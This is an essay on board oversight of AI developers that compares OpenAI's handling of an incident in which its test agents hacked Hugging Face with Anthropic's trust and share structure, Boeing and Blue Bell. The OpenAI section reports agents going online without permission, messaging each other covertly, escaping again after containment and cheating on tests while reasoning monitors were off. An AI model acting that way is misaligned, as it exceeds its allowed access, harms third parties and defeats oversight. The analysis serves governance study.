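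There is little evidence about May and June besides OpenAI's own account. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They could establish what the agents did that week, but they were not asked to find out who at OpenAI had seen the earlier signs or whom those people told.

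### Signals that nobody saw and signals that stayed low

The misuse of accounts on 13 May is the clearest case of a warning sign that nobody recognised. OpenAI disclosed part of it in August. In September an independent researcher in Germany, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that agents had also probed Hugging Face's systems that day, though he saw no sign that they got in. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, he told Reuters that catching this in May could have prevented the July breach. The article also says that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders had made them public, so executives could hardly have told directors about those any earlier.

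The observation in late May is harder to classify. The internal team saw that agents were on the internet without permission, so it must have known that something had gone wrong. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) maintains that nobody yet understood the wider implications. It describes cheating on tests as a common problem in AI training, and the team may have taken this for another example. OpenAI has not identified the team or explained how far up the observation went, but it admits that the leaders who dealt with the July outage were unaware of the messages. The late-May signal is therefore best described as at least partly recognised but not passed up.

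By 27 June the on-call staff had linked the alarm to a particular test and worked out that agents were using the shared system to exchange messages. They could have had the test stopped, but they advised against it. The warning seems to have gone no higher, because eight days later the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the messages. By the end of June, two groups of staff had noticed the behaviour that would matter most in July, and apparently neither had told those leaders.

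The leaders heard about the compromised system on 5 July and acted on it. Staff took it offline, removed the exposed credentials and rebuilt it, and the tests restarted two days later. By 8 July the agents had found another way out. If the leaders had known that the agents had been communicating for weeks, they might have suspected a problem with the models and paused the tests for longer. This is a guess, but OpenAI comes close to conceding it. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in a summary published the same day that they "should have".

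OpenAI has since reversed the presumption that the on-call staff followed in June, under which somebody had to make a case for stopping. For the most severe alerts, responders now have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a much better rule for a tired engineer who gets an alarm at night and doesn't want to hold up a colleague's work.

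### Two employees and a release date

The most troubling warning reached executives. On 29 September 2026, Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman of the New York Times reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the breach with concerns that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures in response. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) credits the three reporters with the story, and the Indian newspaper DT Next carried their article.

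This incident is the most direct public evidence of how commercial pressure acts below the board. The directors of OpenAI's public benefit corporation (PBC) must consider only the mission when they decide a safety question, but that rule has no effect on decisions they don't know about. Nothing public suggests that the safety question in this incident ever reached them. Executives with a launch date to meet seem to have settled it by email.

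The gap that the employees worried about was also real. OpenAI has tools that read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of misbehaviour, but it admits that they weren't running on the tests that led to the breach. It estimates that the current version of these tools would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate after improving the tools with this incident in mind, so it may be too favourable.

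The Times saw the messages, but the claim that nothing changed afterwards rests on unnamed employees. The Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as its article discloses. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a release date can't directly explain any hurry in testing it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has not described as a prototype, played a smaller part. The emails are good evidence that executives put the schedule ahead of a safety concern, but weaker evidence that the schedule caused this breach.

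Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, told the Times that the company takes all security concerns seriously, has internal channels for reporting safety issues and has slowed some of its development. In the remarks the Times printed, he neither denied the exchange of emails nor explained it. An internal channel is of limited use here, because the employees did reach the top of the company but may have had no way to take their concerns beyond it.

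The composition of the board made this worse. Employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions about security, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved. Not For Private Gain points out that Altman is the only member of management on the board. Brockman was a director in 2023 but no longer is. So the executives who knew most about security weren't on the board, and Altman may not have known much about it. At least some directors almost certainly knew about ChatGPT before its launch, but possibly none knew about the alarm of 27 June 2026.

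### What the safety committee heard

In an announcement on 21 July, after the damage was done, OpenAI first publicly connected its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) with the incident. OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on new restrictions in its research systems and their effects. OpenAI had linked its models to the breach only the day before, so "regularly" may have referred more to planned briefings than to ones already held. It gave no date for the first briefing.

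According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, the company posted on X on 25 July that it was conducting a thorough review in which the committee was involved. In an update to the July announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the committee's role as "oversight". On 28 July, the company promised to go over the results with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of safety leaders, once the review was complete. According to the technical report of 26 August, teams reported regularly to "executive leadership" during the emergency. The report mentions the committee in one general sentence about its duties, with no account of what it heard or decided.

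OpenAI has disclosed little of what readers would need to judge the committee. It has not said whether the committee heard before the breach about the late-May observation, the alarm of 27 June or the compromised system of 5 July. It also has not said whether anyone consulted the committee about resuming the tests, or whether the two employees' emails reached it.

The committee most likely heard nothing until July, and probably not before the 20th. The leaders in charge of incident response didn't know about the messages on 5 July, so they couldn't have told the committee about them. They could have reported the compromised system, but at the time it may have looked like an ordinary security problem that staff had fixed within a day. This is inference, and a dated set of minutes could disprove it.

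Even a well-informed committee might have struggled to act, because its power to halt releases may not extend to internal tests.

The new arrangements for incidents may not help the committee much either. OpenAI is writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. Those rules address the failures of late May and 27 June. But OpenAI's published outline is about safety and security staff, and it sets no point at which the committee must be told of an incident. Under those rules, an engineer's warning could reach an executive promptly and go no further, as apparently happened with the two employees' emails.

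The board's insulation from investors explains very little of this. Nothing public suggests that Microsoft or any other investor knew of the warnings, and Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. A director appointed by an investor would have depended on the same executives for information as everyone else. Such a director might have pressed harder for answers after 5 July, because OpenAI was preparing for a possible stock-market listing that a scandal could spoil. But the listing would also have been a reason to keep to the release schedule.

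### Three dismissals and a letter

If warnings can stop with executives, it matters whether staff feel able to go around them. Two months after the breach became public, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October 2026, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the breach, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

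On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee, whose members are directors, and to the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety assessors work inside the company, to ensure that people can still monitor its models, and to clarify how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They also warned that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

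OpenAI gave Korbak, Balesni and Wang different reasons in person. Korbak wrote in a post, reported in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that the company told him it no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models. OpenAI told Balesni that he talked too much to outside safety groups. He took this as a hint that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. OpenAI told Wang that she had opened an executive's email. She replied that she had been given access to the inbox for recruiting, had asked IT to remove that access, and had reported the mistake to the executive within minutes.

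OpenAI's research leaders responded on 9 October in a statement that Financial Express printed in full. They wrote that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company told NPR each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations.

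Outsiders can't settle who is right, because OpenAI has not described the violations. It says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is a normal policy but also convenient here. Some circumstances favour the company. Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and was glad he was allowed to say so, which suggests that the company had tolerated open criticism for some time. The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR, but ITPro reported that OpenAI announced agreements in November with four outside evaluators, including METR. However, according to the letter, the investigation was unprecedented and OpenAI was still writing policies for it as it went, so "clear policies" is an odd description.

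### What staff may conclude about talking to directors

Neither side claims that OpenAI dismissed anyone for talking to a director, but the letter mentions the board twice. Balesni wrote that he had done his monitoring work in discussion with board members and senior executives, and that he understood they supported it. If so, his contact with directors did not save his job, though there is no public sign of whether those directors knew about the dismissal beforehand. The three also mentioned rumours that they had shared a "board-level memo", and said nobody had ever put that allegation to them. If it was part of OpenAI's case, the company may have objected to board papers being shared outside the board, which a company has good reason to forbid.

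If OpenAI's account is accurate, an employee may raise any concern but can lose her job over how she handles the documents that support it. A director can do little with a concern that comes without evidence, as the 2023 board found when it relied on second-hand accounts of Altman's conduct. Employees therefore need to know whether they may send the committee a test log or an internal message. OpenAI could settle this by stating that the committee's members may receive any safety document from any employee. Its reply to the letter did not mention such a rule.

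If the researchers are right that OpenAI dismissed them for working closely with outsiders and then gave other reasons, staff can't protect themselves by following the rules, because they don't know which rules count. Wang told those still at OpenAI that they "could be next, without being told why". Sensible employees who believed her would keep quiet about their concerns, or wait to raise them until they had another job.

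An older case suggests the same thing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI dismissed in 2024, says he received a formal warning after sharing a memo about weak security with directors, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* finds his account credible and suggests it may have shaped how people interpreted the 2026 dismissals. This is one man's account of his own dismissal, but two such stories in under three years may be enough to make staff cautious, even without proof.

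Their caution also affects what executives tell the board. In the earlier worked example, an executive facing a board that vetoes half of troubled launches does better to admit a problem if there is a 30 percent chance it will come out anyway. If fear among staff lowers that chance to 10 percent, she does better to hide it. The dismissals could therefore deprive the committee of information even if OpenAI had excellent reasons for them, because people inside the company doubt those reasons. A detailed explanation to the committee, if not to the public, would at least let directors judge whether the three employees had been careless or had been among their better sources.

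The letter shows that staff can reach the committee without going through the chief executive. But the people who wrote it had already lost their jobs, and the public reply came from OpenAI's research leaders rather than the directors it was addressed to.

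## Anthropic: a trust that chooses directors and founders who hold the votes

Most directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also sit on the board of the company it controls. Anthropic, whose seven co-founders all came from OpenAI, divided oversight between two bodies instead. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust choose most of the directors, and the directors oversee the executives. The trustees may therefore know too little about the company's models or about whether the directors are doing their job.

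Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised a record $81.3 billion from the share sale and another $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Its October prospectus sets out who controls what.

### Five kinds of share

NDTV Profit describes five classes of share.

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
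| T | The trust, which holds a single share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders, which holds a single share | 50.1 percent on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One vote per share |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only |
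| N | Mainly Anthropic's business partners | None on general matters, unless the law requires it |

The Class T and Class F shares carry no right to profits. The founders make their money from the Class A shares they also own. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, all Class A shares together have 49.9 percent of the general vote, and each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC. Any four founders can therefore outvote every other shareholder. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, need to persuade only two other founders.

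The trust's majority on the board depends on a seat it doesn't fully control. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the trust elects three of the seven directors on its own and nominates a fourth. News reports usually count the fourth seat as the trust's, but the trust can neither appoint nor remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. The founders' votes decide the other three seats. In September these belonged to the two Amodeis and a director whom Anthropic had yet to name, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

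The trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei themselves and would need four directors to vote to dismiss him. The three directors who owe their seats to the founders would probably refuse, so all three of the trust's own directors would have to agree, along with a fourth director whom the trustees couldn't replace without the founders' consent. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trustees may be unable to remove a majority of the board.

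The founders also have a say in whether the trust survives. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Fortune (2026) still described an investors' "kill switch" in June. Under the terms that NPR reported after the listing, dissolving the trust requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority of the voting shareholders. If the founders' 50.1 percent counts towards that majority, the seven could dissolve the trust without any other shareholder's support. But each founder has a veto, so the trust can't be dissolved as long as one of them wants to keep it. The change protects the trust better against outside investors and makes it depend more on the founders.

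The founders' extra votes start to lapse once two or fewer founders or successors remain. According to KSL, the board will then divide into three groups of directors who serve three-year terms. This staggered board is hard for a hostile buyer to take over because only about a third of the seats come up for election each year, but it also protects directors who aren't paying attention.

Investors have also lost the board seat that Anthropic created in 2023 for a director elected by its newer investors, so that their views would be directly represented. None of the seven seats in the prospectus is set aside for investors in that way. However, Anthropic's directors can now learn from a share price and analysts' reports, which OpenAI's directors still lack. Gadinis expects much more information to come out because so many people will be asking the company questions, but most of them will be asking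 about revenue.

### What trustees and directors are entitled to receive

Most of the rights to safety information come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. Under the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers what the models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, which safeguards are in place, and why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The table shows what Anthropic promises each body under the policy.

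| Matter | Directors | Trustees |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Report and staff's comments on it | Receive both after executives approve the report | Same |
| Risk Report that relies heavily on comparison with rivals | Must approve it | Must approve it |
| Briefings on training, tests, safeguards and risk | No specific promise | Regular |
| Staff reports of possible breaches | Quarterly updates, and prompt notice of serious confirmed cases | No specific promise |
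| Plan for improving safeguards | Receive it | Receive it |
| Choice of outside reviewers | Anthropic consults them | Must approve it |
| Changes to the policy | Must approve them | The board consults them |

Anthropic added the trustees' right to briefings to the policy on 29 April 2026, along with their powers over outside review. The trustees also have an older right, under the company's founding document, to advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the business. As Morley and colleagues describe it, this right does not let the trustees block those actions.

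For an ordinary Risk Report, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether a model's development or release can go ahead. The policy says they then send the report and their decision "promptly" to the directors and trustees, so the board learns of the decision after executives have made it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, reviews major releases beforehand and can delay them. Anthropic's directors could demand to do the same, since they have the ordinary legal authority of any board, but the policy doesn't make such reviews routine.

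Anthropic does better than OpenAI on problems that nobody thinks to mention to the board. In the invented OpenAI example earlier, a monitoring system was off for a month and nobody told the board. Each Anthropic Risk Report must describe noteworthy cases in which the company's safeguards departed, even temporarily, from what the previous report described. If that report covered the monitoring system, the next one should include the lapse. The directors and trustees would then learn of it without having to ask, which OpenAI's published terms don't guarantee.

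They might hear too late, though. At OpenAI, about six weeks passed between staff noticing agents on the internet without permission and the break-in at Hugging Face. If reports come out every three to six months, six weeks could easily pass without one. The policy does require a separate public analysis within 30 days if Anthropic decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has already analysed, but the 30 days don't begin until somebody recognises the danger.

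Trustees and directors also read the same report, which the company's own experts drafted. This helps the trustees ask a director what she did about a problem on a particular page. But if the report leaves a problem out, both bodies miss it, so the second layer of oversight adds much less protection than it would with a separate source of information.

### How staff can reach the board

An Anthropic employee who suspects a breach of the policy can report it anonymously and choose who receives the report. The options include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't work under that officer. The company must investigate and must tell the board every quarter about the reports it receives, including those it couldn't confirm. If it confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly. In March 2026, Anthropic published an update to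 its separate rules on these reports. The update added reporting channels and gave staff an informal way to ask whether something might be a breach.

This requirement might have helped the two OpenAI employees whose emails about poor monitoring apparently got no further than executives. If they had worked at Anthropic and filed the same complaint as a possible breach, it would have had to appear in the next quarterly update to the board, even if every executive thought it was wrong. Including it would take almost no effort, and the requirement makes it much harder for a warning to stop with the people who have a launch date to meet.

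The reporting channel has gaps. It covers breaches of the policy, so an employee who thinks the policy itself is too weak has no breach to report. Executives presumably write the quarterly updates. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, one recipient must be a board member, but the policy doesn't require that person to be independent, and Dario and Daniela Amodei are both board members. The policy doesn't require that a board member receive complaints about the chief executive. It also doesn't require anyone to tell the trustees what staff have reported, so they could reappoint a director without knowing that she had ignored repeated complaints.

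Anthropic promises to protect staff from retaliation for making reports. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that could discourage anyone from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI's old exit terms discouraged people from doing so.

Another safeguard is the number of people who read the Risk Report. At least 200 employees receive the final version without redactions, and any of them may notice an omission. As in the earlier worked example, that gives executives more reason to report a problem themselves. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to receive the full report. They now get one with minimal redactions, because Anthropic decided that some material was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. Two hundred people are less than 4 percent of Anthropic's 5,300 employees, so it matters a lot whether that group includes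 the people who ran the tests.

### Outside reviewers

The trustees' most useful new power is to request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report. Anthropic selects the reviewers, but the trustees must approve them. Neither the reviewing organisation nor its individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals may not have close personal relationships with anyone who works there. The reviewers receive almost everything, since Anthropic may redact only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. They can publish their criticisms as long as they don't reveal confidential details.

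This gives part-time trustees some of the expertise they lack, from people whose careers don't depend on Anthropic's executives. A reviewer judges whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, and whether the company hid too much from the public, a judgement outsiders can't make for themselves.

But the policy promises reviewers access only to the report, and says only that Anthropic expects to spend "some time" answering follow-up questions. It doesn't give them a right to interview staff, search the company's messages or run their own tests, so they will probably be much better at catching weak arguments than missing facts. They can also start late, because Anthropic may send them the report up to a week after the directors and trustees get it, and it asks for comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it would like to complete the review before the directors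 and trustees see the report, and that it may eventually require this. That would be a clear improvement, at least for reports that the trustees have to approve.

If the trustees don't request a full review, Anthropic has to commission one only when two conditions are met. First, the report covers a model that could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or that shows AI research is dramatically speeding up. Second, the public version leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the first condition a very high bar, so outside review of most reports depends on Anthropic volunteering or the trustees asking.

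### Who the trustees and directors are

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. Jason Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and Paul Christiano, now a director of OpenAI's nonprofit, was the group's specialist in AI alignment. The other three, Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah and Zach Robinson, ran charities. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

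Shah still chairs the trust. Newer trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. One-year terms make it easy to replace a trustee who has lost interest, but also to lose one who has just learned how the company works.

Bernanke and Fontaine may be very good at the trust's original job of choosing directors, which is mostly a matter of judging people, and they have had plenty of practice at that. But to approve a Risk Report, a trustee has to decide whether a test shows that a model is safe or whether the model behaved well because it could tell it was being tested. The 2026 changes to the policy therefore increased the technical knowledge that trustees need, and trustees seem likely to have to use their right to call in reviewers regularly.

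Directors appointed by the trust became a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that the trustees had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic had promised that the trust would elect a majority by 2027. Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the trust, answers "Kinda" to the question of whether it really does. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, is the lead independent director. Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee.

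A drug company has to prove to regulators that a product is safe before selling it, so Narasimhan should be used to asking for evidence. But he also runs a very large company, and neither he nor Liddell is an AI researcher. OpenAI's committee includes Kolter and Christiano, who could read a technical report and notice what is missing. The scaling policy doesn't mention Anthropic's committee, so its members seem to have no special right to information or role in approving a release.

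### Founders in the boardroom

The Amodeis supply the technical knowledge that the outside directors lack. Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president for research before he helped found Anthropic, and he can explain test results to the board himself. The other directors can question two managers who know the business thoroughly, whereas Altman is the only manager on OpenAI's board in 2026.

How much this helps depends on what the founders choose to tell the others. The three executives on OpenAI's board in 2023 didn't keep the other directors informed. A founder who thinks a problem is under control may see no reason to bring it up. The outside directors then think they are well informed because the experts are in the room, even though they hear only what the experts consider worth mentioning.

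Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister, also chairs the board, which usually brings a good deal of influence over what directors discuss. She also has a seat on the nominating committee, according to the prospectus. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations but exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder has most of the power to elect directors. KSL reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust. The trust's control of the board therefore allows a founder to sit on the committee whose consent the trust needs for its fourth director.

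It is reasonable for someone to have a veto over the trustees' choice for the seventh seat, because the trustees elect their own successors, have no money at stake, and could choose a director who is badly unsuited to running a company worth more than $1 trillion. But this doesn't justify giving the veto to the executives whom that director will oversee, since the independent directors could hold it and protect Anthropic just as well against a bad appointment.

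### The case for the design

Anthropic's argument for the trust begins with harm to outsiders. A customer who dislikes Anthropic's terms can refuse them, but someone harmed by a dangerous model never agreed to anything. Directors who answer only to shareholders have little reason to protect that person. Anthropic therefore made the trust a shareholder that doesn't benefit from profits, and left ordinary business to the board. It expected the trustees to focus on long-range questions, such as whether executives had good reason to test a model carefully instead of rushing to be first.

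This separation avoids one of OpenAI's difficulties in 2023, when a few people had to watch the company closely and also decide whether to dismiss its chief executive. Trustees who are less closely involved have a smaller job, somewhat like that of a Danish foundation that owns a company. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors during that crisis that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic. But when asked whether it could, Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic about the design, said "Yes, I think we could" see it happen, in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. She seems to be right, at least on paper, because four directors can still dismiss the chief executive, even though the trustees can't.

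Because the founders hold the votes, a large investor can't threaten to replace the Amodeis, which leaves them freer to turn down money. In the prospectus, Anthropic points to its restricted release of Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and to its decision not to build image and video generators. The restricted release is decent evidence of restraint. Not building the generators also saved computing power for work that Anthropic thought more important, so it is hard to know how much the company gave up. Management made both choices, so they are better evidence of the founders' intentions than of whether anyone could stop them if those intentions changed.

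In 2023, Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said it was not yet ready to recommend the design to others.

### Has the trust ever said no?

There is no public case of the trustees overruling Anthropic's management. The essay *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued in 2024 that the company had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Since then the trustees have appointed a majority of the board, but Anthropic appeared to welcome the appointment that created the majority, so it is little evidence that the trustees could make one the company opposed.

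Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, quotes several doubters who spoke to The Verge. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, has little hope that the trust will be an important check now that the company is public, because trustees have no say in daily decisions. A former employee didn't believe the trust had "any meaningful power". Chaudhry is right that trustees have no say in daily decisions, but Anthropic never meant them to. The former employee may know more than outsiders, but is anonymous and gives no example.

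The lack of public disagreement between the trustees and management is weak evidence by itself. The trustees may have agreed with management on everything important, changed its mind in private, or known too little to object. OpenAI's committee also had no public record of disagreement until Kolter testified that it had formally delayed two releases. If the trust published a similar count, even without naming any models, the public would learn more than it would from another description of the trust's powers.

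It's also unclear who would act if the trustees neglected their duty. The trust exists for a purpose, so it has no beneficiaries who could take it to court. The 2023 agreement instead let the company enforce it, along with groups of stockholders who had held enough shares for long enough. The trust is supposed to restrain these same parties, so they have little reason to sue trustees for doing nothing, though they might sue them for doing too much. By contrast, two attorneys general can enforce OpenAI's promises.

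### The end of the unilateral promise

Until February 2026, Anthropic's scaling policy committed the company not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. The third version of the policy dropped this commitment. Anthropic now lists the safeguards it thinks the whole industry should adopt, but says that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay if it has a significant lead over everyone else, or if all its serious rivals have strong safeguards that it has yet to match.

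Its reasoning is that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the world may become less safe. This could well be true, but every developer can make the same argument about the others, and a company with investors to satisfy will find it easier than most to believe.

The change also affects what a board needs to know. To enforce a fixed rule, directors need to know only whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are ready. The new approach can require them to judge how much danger Anthropic adds beyond the danger from its competitors' models. To do that, they need to know what the competitors have built and how well it is protected, and nearly all of that information will come from executives who want to go ahead.

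As a check, Anthropic requires both the board and the trust to approve the Risk Report if this kind of comparison plays "a major role" in a decision to proceed. This is the nearest thing the trustees have to a veto over a model, and most critics of the trust underrate it. Its weakness is that executives write the report. They can describe the comparison as minor, or conclude that the absolute risk is low, and then no vote is necessary. An outside reviewer could challenge that description, so trustees have good reason to request a review before accepting it.

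The timing is also awkward, because the trust's appointees became a majority of the board only in April, after the February rewrite. The board had to approve that rewrite in consultation with the trust, but Anthropic's published log of changes doesn't record what the trustees thought of it.

### Pressure from people who own shares

NPR reports that Anthropic's employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, or about $44 million each on average. Each co-founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion. The founders have pledged 80 percent of their shares to charity, which would still leave each of them with at least $4 billion. OpenAI's employees had much less money at stake in a share sale when they threatened to leave in 2023.

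Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a fight over whether to delay a model, founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their powers. He also expects the share price to fall when Anthropic makes costly decisions for the sake of safety. Neither the trust nor the founders' votes can protect the company from that. Investors can't remove the directors, but a falling share price would shrink employees' savings, and executives would have to face those employees.

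Dario Amodei answered such worries at the listing ceremony. He said that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe and will stay under human control, and that it would "not bend to either business nor political pressure". He may well mean it, but his promise is stronger than the company's policy, which allows Anthropic to go ahead with a dangerous model if rivals are doing the same and the board and trustees approve. If the trustees ever receive a Risk Report that uses rivals' conduct to justify going ahead, they could start by asking him which promise applies.

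## Boeing and Meta: what investors did and did not bring to the board

No founder or trustees controlled the board of Boeing, the aircraft maker, so shareholders could vote out every director. The directors knew about the 737 MAX's sales, cost and production schedule, but a Delaware court's 2021 opinion suggests they knew very little about whether it was safe. Two of the airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Exposure to investors may therefore not be enough to keep directors informed about safety.

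### What Boeing's directors heard about

Shareholders sued the directors, and in September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery let their main claim go ahead. Their complaint drew on Boeing's own board papers and emails. The judge, Morgan Zurn, took the shareholders' allegations as true, as the court in the Blue Bell case had done, so her opinion reflects only one side's reading of those documents.

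No committee of Boeing's board had the job of overseeing aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk. Directors got no regular safety reports, and managers' occasional updates were mostly favourable. Employees could complain to their managers, but the company had no process for passing safety complaints on to the board. Managers knew that a faulty reading from a single sensor could cause new software on the MAX to push the plane's nose down. This happened in both crashes, and the directors apparently hadn't heard about the problem before the first.

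Boeing's directors heard much more about speed and money. The company launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a fuel-efficient Airbus model, and the board tracked how fast the company could develop and build it, and at what cost. An investor would have asked about the same things.

Boeing's board had business experience. One director had run an airline, and the lead director, David Calhoun, worked for the investment firm Blackstone. Having a professional investor on the board evidently didn't fill the gap, but Calhoun did not represent a large owner, so he is not a fair test of the private-equity model that Gilson and Gordon recommend.

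The first crash should have changed what the board asked for, but the directors did not discuss it together until almost four weeks later, on an optional telephone call. By then the press had reported that Boeing had not told airlines about the software. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive and board chair, assured directors that Boeing had not withheld anything, and they accepted this. In February 2019, the month before the second crash, they decided to postpone any investigation of their own until the regulators had finished.

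Investors were no quicker than Boeing's directors to recognize the danger. The company's shares reached a record high in early March 2019, about a week before the second 737 MAX crash, so directors saw no sign of trouble in the share price.

Boeing's board was exposed to investors, yet it had much the same information gap as OpenAI's board of 2023, which was insulated from them. There is no sign that Boeing's investors knew something its directors didn't. The lack of a reporting system explains more of the oversight failure than the board's exposure to investors does. The directors' passivity after the first crash also explains more, because by then they knew enough to ask questions.

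### The duty to set up a reporting system

The shareholders relied on the *Caremark* duty, named after a health-care company whose settlement the Court of Chancery approved in 1996. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the duty in 2006, in *Stone v. Ritter*, and said that directors breach it if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. Both count as bad faith, and therefore as disloyalty. A company's charter can protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty.

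The ice-cream maker Blue Bell is an example of a complete failure of board oversight. According to the allegations set out in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), inspectors kept finding problems at the company's plants from 2009, such as condensation dripping into cartons. The company's own tests found listeria five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. Yet the board's minutes for 2014 record only good news on such matters: a favourable report from a Texas environmental regulator in April and a sanitation audit in September that "went well".

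In February 2015, Texas health officials told Blue Bell that they too had found listeria in its products. The board met six days later and did not discuss it. Directors did not hear about the problem until the company announced a limited recall the following week, and they left the response to management. Within two months Blue Bell had recalled everything it made. Eight people fell ill and three of them died.

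The lower court had dismissed the case partly because managers regularly briefed the board on operations. It thought the shareholder was really complaining that the oversight system had worked badly. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that managers at any company will mention operations at a board meeting, and that letting them choose what to mention is not an oversight system. It called food safety "mission critical" for a company that sells only ice cream.

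Blue Bell also got an investor director, though only after the deaths. The recall left the company short of cash, and a fund that rescued it received a board seat with a third of the votes. The fund's director proposed that Paul Kruse, whose family had long run Blue Bell, should no longer be both chief executive and chair. The board agreed, but it reversed its decision after Kruse threatened to resign as chief executive. Only the fund's director and one other voted against the reversal, and their votes were not enough to stop it.

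### Why shareholders usually lose

The judge in *Caremark* called a claim of this kind "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. A shareholder must present specific facts suggesting that directors knew they were neglecting their duty, and usually has to get them from the company's own records. Because the claim belongs to the company, the shareholder must also show that the board couldn't fairly decide whether to sue. The Blue Bell plaintiff lost in the lower court partly because he had cast doubt on the impartiality of directors with seven of the board's fifteen votes and needed eight.

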